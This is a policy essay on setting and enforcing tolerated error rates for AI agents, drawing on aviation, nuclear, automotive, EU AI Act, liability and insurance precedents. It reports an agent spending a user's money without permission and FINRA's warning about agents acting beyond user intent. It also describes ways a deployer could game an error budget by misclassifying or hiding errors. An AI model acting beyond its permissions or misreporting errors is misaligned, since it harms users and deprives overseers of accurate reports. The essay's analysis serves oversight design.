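A failure of the order limit needs the fastest response. A fleet that uses its full budget makes about one dangerous error a year, so without the order limit it would use up the year's tolerance for serious losses in less than four days. The platform should test the order limit every night and stop all trading if the limit fails.

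#### Restoring permissions

American aviation has rules of this kind for twin-engine aircraft on routes far from any airport. The permission, called ETOPS, specifies how many minutes' flying time the aircraft may be from a place to land. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sets a limit on how often engines may shut down in flight. The limit gets stricter as the permission gets wider:

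| Permission | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes (207 in the North Pacific) | 0.03 |
| Beyond that | 0.02 |

An airline that goes over its limit must review its operations for common causes and systemic errors, and report to the regulator within 30 days.

An aircraft type also needs a record of reliable service to get permission. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, normally requires 250,000 hours of service with the same combination of aircraft and engine, and a shutdown rate low enough for the permission the manufacturer wants. Under an earlier procedure that the FAA describes, permission for 180 minutes normally required at least a year of reliable operation at 120 minutes.

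The trading platform could restore permissions in the same gradual way. It would first have to find and fix the cause of the errors, then complete eight weeks without a misconfiguration, or about twelve weeks with one or sixteen with two, before moving up one step. This test should replace the 12-month count during recovery. Otherwise, a platform that had too many misconfigurations in January and fixed the cause in February would remain restricted until the next January. After an irreversible act, the platform should also install a barrier that makes the act impossible and test it about 300 times before restoring the permission.

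### Gaming the budget

If the limit is a rate, the platform can allow itself more errors by making more configurations. For example, reconfiguring every agent twice a week would allow 40 errors a year instead of 20. Limiting the number of errors instead removes this incentive.

The platform can gain even more from optimistic inputs. If it claims that the order limit misses only 0.1% of dangerous errors, rather than 1%, its budget rises from 20 to 200. The regulator should accept the lower rate only after 3,000 tests with no misses, and should keep using 1% until then.

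Classification is harder to police. The platform can call a dangerous error harmless, or describe a wrong setting as a software bug or a customer's choice. Thurgood requires a team to work on reliability if miscategorised errors hid a breach of the target, and that rule is worth copying. But Thurgood also lets a team carry on with other work when a company-wide network fault caused the outage, and sends disputes about the budget to the company's chief technology officer. Neither rule suits errors that harm outsiders. A person loses the same money even if the platform's model supplier was at fault, so the error should still count. An executive of the platform should not decide disputes about the budget.

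The platform can also hide errors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American nuclear plants, faces the same problem because plant operators report their own performance figures. Its inspectors verify those figures, according to the NRC's *ROP Framework*. Poor results lead to more inspections and, in serious cases, an order or suspension of the licence. The commission generally reserves fines for offences such as deliberately reporting false information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns. Operators therefore have less reason to hide a bad result, because lying about it can bring a fine that the result alone usually would not. The NRC also ties its responses to published thresholds, which leaves less room for bargaining once a plant crosses one.

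### Whether an error budget licenses harm

An error budget can look like permission to hurt people. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), writing on Google's cloud blog, compare it to a household budget and tell readers that "it's OK to spend" it. That advice is harmless when errors only slow down a website, but it would be appalling to say to someone who has lost their savings, especially if they never agreed to the risk.

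One reply is that every agent that can harm outsiders has some chance of doing so, whether or not anyone sets a budget. Without a budget, the platform might make 20 errors a year or 500, and the regulator would have no agreed point at which to step in. The only way to bring the risk to zero is not to run the agents. That may be the right decision for some uses, and calculating the budget helps to identify them. For example, if the platform had no order limit and could not build one, it would need fifteen years to show that it was safe enough, so the regulator should refuse permission.

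A budget also need not excuse the errors within it. American airlines must report every unplanned engine shutdown on these long routes within 96 hours, investigate the cause and take corrective action that the regulator accepts, even if their shutdown rate is far below the limit. The limit only determines when a wider review begins. An agent's budget can work the same way. The platform would correct every error it finds and still have to buy any further safeguard worth its cost.

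The objection is still partly right. The invented regulator accepts one serious loss per platform every 100 years, so if 100 such platforms operate, somebody will suffer a serious loss about once a year. The regulator can use the arithmetic to see what it is agreeing to on the victims' behalf, but not to justify the loss to them.

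## Who sets the limit and how it is enforced

The regulator of the hypothetical trading platform tolerated one serious loss to outsiders every 100 years. Real regulators seldom start from such a figure. Some list the controls a firm must have without setting a numerical limit, while others ask the firm to argue that its system is safe enough. Where neither kind of requirement applies, the main pressure on a firm is the threat of a lawsuit.

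| Arrangement | Who chooses the number | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical ceiling | The regulator | The regulator, or an outside body that holds the logs | Tighter permissions or a halt, even if nobody was hurt |
| Required controls | Nobody | Inspectors, who look for each control | A fine, or an order to add the missing control |
| Safety case | The deployer, subject to review | A regulator or independent assessor | Refusal or loss of approval |
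| Liability with insurance | The deployer, guided by what it expects to pay | The insurer beforehand, a court afterwards | Damages and a higher premium |

### Ceilings and lists of controls

A ceiling lets the regulator step in before anyone loses money. If the platform makes its 21st error of the year, the stop rules apply even though the order limit caught every dangerous one. But a single ceiling for all platforms would be a mistake, because the safe error rate depends on how good each platform's barriers are.

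A regulator that requires controls does not have to choose a numerical limit. The American rule on market access, Rule 15c3-5, takes this approach, as does most of the newer guidance on agents. In its 2026 oversight report, the brokers' regulator FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval or beyond what the user intended, and suggests that firms monitor what their agents can access, record what they do and restrict their behaviour. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, including agents, and assess the risk of each one.

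Singapore also has voluntary guidance for organisations in general, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before deployment and to require human approval for some actions, such as irreversible ones. Neither FINRA nor the two Singaporean authorities specify a permitted error rate in their guidance.

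An inspector can easily confirm that a control exists, but the control may be too weak to help. Citigroup's London desk had a hard block on single orders before its $444 billion error, but the block was set at $2 billion.

### Safety cases and the UN's driving rules

In a safety case, the company sets out claims about its system's safety, the arguments for them and the supporting evidence. For the invented platform, the main claim might be that its agents cause no more than one serious loss a century. The company would use the harm equation to argue for this claim, and its evidence would include 7,800 configurations without an error and 300 successful tests of the order limit.

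The largest recent experiment with this approach began in June 2026, when the UN's forum for vehicle standards adopted two instruments on automated driving. They cover cars that can do all the driving in specified conditions, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two instruments differ in legal force. The UN Regulation, which falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU and Japan, binds the countries that apply it. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to turn it into law.

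The technical requirements are the same in both:

- The driving system must be free from unreasonable risk.
- It must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human.
- The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which covers the vehicle from development to use on the road, and auditors must examine it.
- After launch, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events to the authorities.

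Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft contained no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The manufacturer has to show that the residual risk is not unreasonable, and the authority decides whether the evidence is good enough. This is looser than the EU's driverless-vehicle rules, which give an indicative death rate.

The binding version is not yet in force. Countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to a United Nations (2026) treaty notice, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 member parties, so 13 objections would block it.

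#### Why the drafters relied less on tests

The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) confirms this was deliberate. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". The record contains no explanation, but the likely reasons are easy to infer.

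A test track can reproduce only a few of the situations a car will meet, and a manufacturer that knows the tests can tune its software to pass them. Even a hundred runs without a crash show only that the crash rate in those situations is probably below 3%, which would be far too high on a public road. Software also changes after approval, so a pass may apply to a version no longer in use. Monitoring can detect problems in the new version.

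The drafters also had to accommodate two legal systems. European authorities approve a vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own. Sidley points out that a safety case can fit both systems. Manufacturers still need test evidence from simulations, tracks and real roads, and authorities may ask for more.

Some of the strongest complaints about the missing numbers came from industry. In comments to the American road-safety regulator, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported the draft rules overall but objected that nobody can currently measure the "competent and careful" driver. It also objected that the draft set no benchmark for "sufficient" validation, so a manufacturer might never know when it had done enough. It wanted regulators and industry to develop measurable acceptance criteria. A deployer of agents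 might want the same, because with a number it would know when it had done enough validation as well as what limit it had to meet.

The other danger is that a safety case turns into paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard that caused the fire. The safety case had left more than 40% of the hazards "open", and nearly everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A deployer that has run its agents for a year without an accident is likely to make the same assumption. The reviewer therefore needs access to the raw logs and should look for evidence against the deployer's claims, not just read the evidence for them.

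### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until it can judge the residual risk "acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. The Act does not define "acceptable". The provider must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, which is the closest the Act comes to a permitted error rate.

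Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by adding backups. Deployers must follow the instructions, so a setting that contradicts them counts as a misconfiguration.

For most kinds of high-risk system, the provider also assesses its own compliance with the Act. This resembles a safety case, except that nobody outside the company has to read it before launch. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

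These duties do not apply yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the EU rushed the law through because the duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
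|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into products that already have EU safety rules, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission wanted the duties to start only once technical standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council and the Parliament insisted on fixed dates instead. Providers might therefore have to judge what is acceptable before any standard can guide them. The duties do not apply to a system already on the market until its design changes significantly, which may happen soon for an agent.

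Many of the agents discussed here fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, which could cover some agents that manage servers, but it does not list share trading. Article 9 concerns health, safety and rights, so a stranger's lost savings would count only if the loss affected one of those.

### The economics of liability

Economists have an argument for not setting a limit at all. If a firm has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will keep adding safeguards until the next one costs more than it saves, so nobody has to tell it what error rate to aim for.

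Suppose each harmful event costs outsiders $1 million, and a firm can choose among four levels of care:

| Harmful events per year | Yearly cost of care | Yearly harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.2 | $250,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| 0.1 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 |

A firm that pays for both prevention and all the harm it causes chooses 0.2 events a year, because going down to 0.1 would cost another $150,000 and prevent only $100,000 of harm. A cost-benefit test with a disproportion factor of 1 sets the same limit. With a factor of 2, the firm would have to go down to 0.1, because the extra cost is less than twice the harm prevented.

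The result depends on the firm expecting to pay the full $1 million each time. In practice:

expected payment per event = chance that victims trace the cause × the smaller of what they claim and what the firm can pay

| Situation | Expected payment per event | Events per year the firm chooses | Yearly harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for everything | $1,000,000 | 0.2 | $200,000 |
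| The firm has only $300,000 | $300,000 | 0.5 | $500,000 |
| 50,000 people lose $20 each, and 1% of them claim | $10,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |
| Victims can trace the cause in one case out of four | $250,000 | 0.5 | $500,000 |

In the second row, going from 0.5 events to 0.2 would cost the firm an extra $150,000 but save it only $90,000. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Agents make the problem worse because a small company can now run thousands of them and do far more damage than it could pay for.

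The situation in the third row is probably the most common. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, a sum few people would sue over. Haykel also describes a passenger who relied on wrong fare advice from Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022 and did not win the case until February 2024. Class actions can combine small claims, but only if the victims know they have lost something and who caused the loss.

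Courts could in theory correct for the last row by multiplying the damages by four. The firm would then face a 25% chance of paying $4 million, which again averages $1 million. But this works only if the court knows how often victims fail to trace the cause and the firm has $4 million. Requiring agents to carry an identifier that links them to their deployer seems more practical.

Another of Haykel's options is a no-fault fund, which pays victims quickly without establishing who was to blame. A levy on deployers could finance it. The fund would help people who cannot trace the agent that harmed them. But a flat levy would give deployers no reason to be careful, so it would have to rise with the harm each deployer's agents could do. Haykel also discusses giving companies immunity from lawsuits if they accept audits and disclose more. This would leave third parties worse off unless such a fund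 replaced the compensation they lose.

Even perfect liability would not hold a firm to the regulator's limit. The firm in the first row would still cause a harmful event every five years, twenty times as often as a regulator would allow if it tolerated one a century.

### The EU's new liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. American courts, by contrast, have typically classed software as a service, according to Haykel.

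The directive partly solves the tracing problem. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, as long as the victim shows that this is likely.

The directive does much less for victims of a misconfigured trading agent. Only individuals can claim, and compensation covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of data not used for work, but excludes purely financial losses. The family of a patient harmed by defective software in the oxygen agent could therefore claim, but someone whose savings shrank when 1,000 agents sold the same share could not. The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers, so a deployer that enters the wrong limit into a sound product would usually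 face claims under national negligence law instead.

### What insurers cover and exclude

Compulsory insurance could solve the problem of the firm with only $300,000. If the policy covers the full $1 million and the premium follows the expected harm, the firm again chooses 0.2 events a year. If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the firm is, safeguards save it nothing and it chooses one event a year. The insurer therefore has to measure the firm's error rate and barriers, as a regulator would.

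Many insurers are trying to avoid the risk instead. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. A deployer whose policy contains such a clause may have no cover for harm its agents cause.

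Insurers worry most about correlated losses. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. For example, an insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim, expects to pay $10 million a year. If a tenth of that chance comes from a shared model failing for every client at the same time, the insurer will owe $1 billion at once about every 1,000 years.

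Some specialist firms do offer cover. Armilla, which sells policies through the Lloyd's of London market, insures companies against claims from customers and other third parties when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The company has given the example of a chatbot whose accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. This is a kind of error-rate limit, but it is measured against the tool's initial performance, so a tool that was always bad would not exceed it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. A deployer would need to check whether such policies cover its own misconfigurations or only model failures.

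### Who should choose the number

The best case for having regulators set the limit is that the people harmed have no say in a deployer's decisions, and a deployer saves money by choosing a looser limit. A regulator can at least answer to those people through elected politicians. It can also limit the combined risk from many firms, which no single deployer can do. A deployer that expects to pay for only part of the harm will also allow more of it, as the liability figures show.

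The best argument for letting deployers set the limit is that they know more about their systems and can act faster than regulators. A deployer knows which settings are dangerous and what its barriers catch, and it can revise its limit the week it adopts a new model. By contrast, Sidley estimates that the UN's draft took about ten years, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties by sixteen months before they had begun. A limit that a regulator set today from the thin data on agents could be badly wrong and still be law in 2030. If it were too strict, it might also keep out agents that make fewer mistakes than the staff they would replace.

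These arguments are mostly about different numbers. The regulator has the better claim to set the limit on how much harm outsiders should tolerate, since that limit doesn't depend on how any particular agent works. The deployer is better placed to propose a misconfiguration rate that keeps its agents within the limit, and should have to defend that rate in a safety case. Two platforms with the same harm limit could then be allowed very different misconfiguration rates, if one has proved that its barriers are better.

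This division of labour needs a regulator with authority over the agent. Trading has one, but an agent that manages cloud servers may not answer to any safety regulator. Its deployer's customers can negotiate a contract that specifies error rates and compensation. A stranger whose data the agent deletes has no contract and has to rely on the courts, and on the deployer still being able to pay when the case ends.
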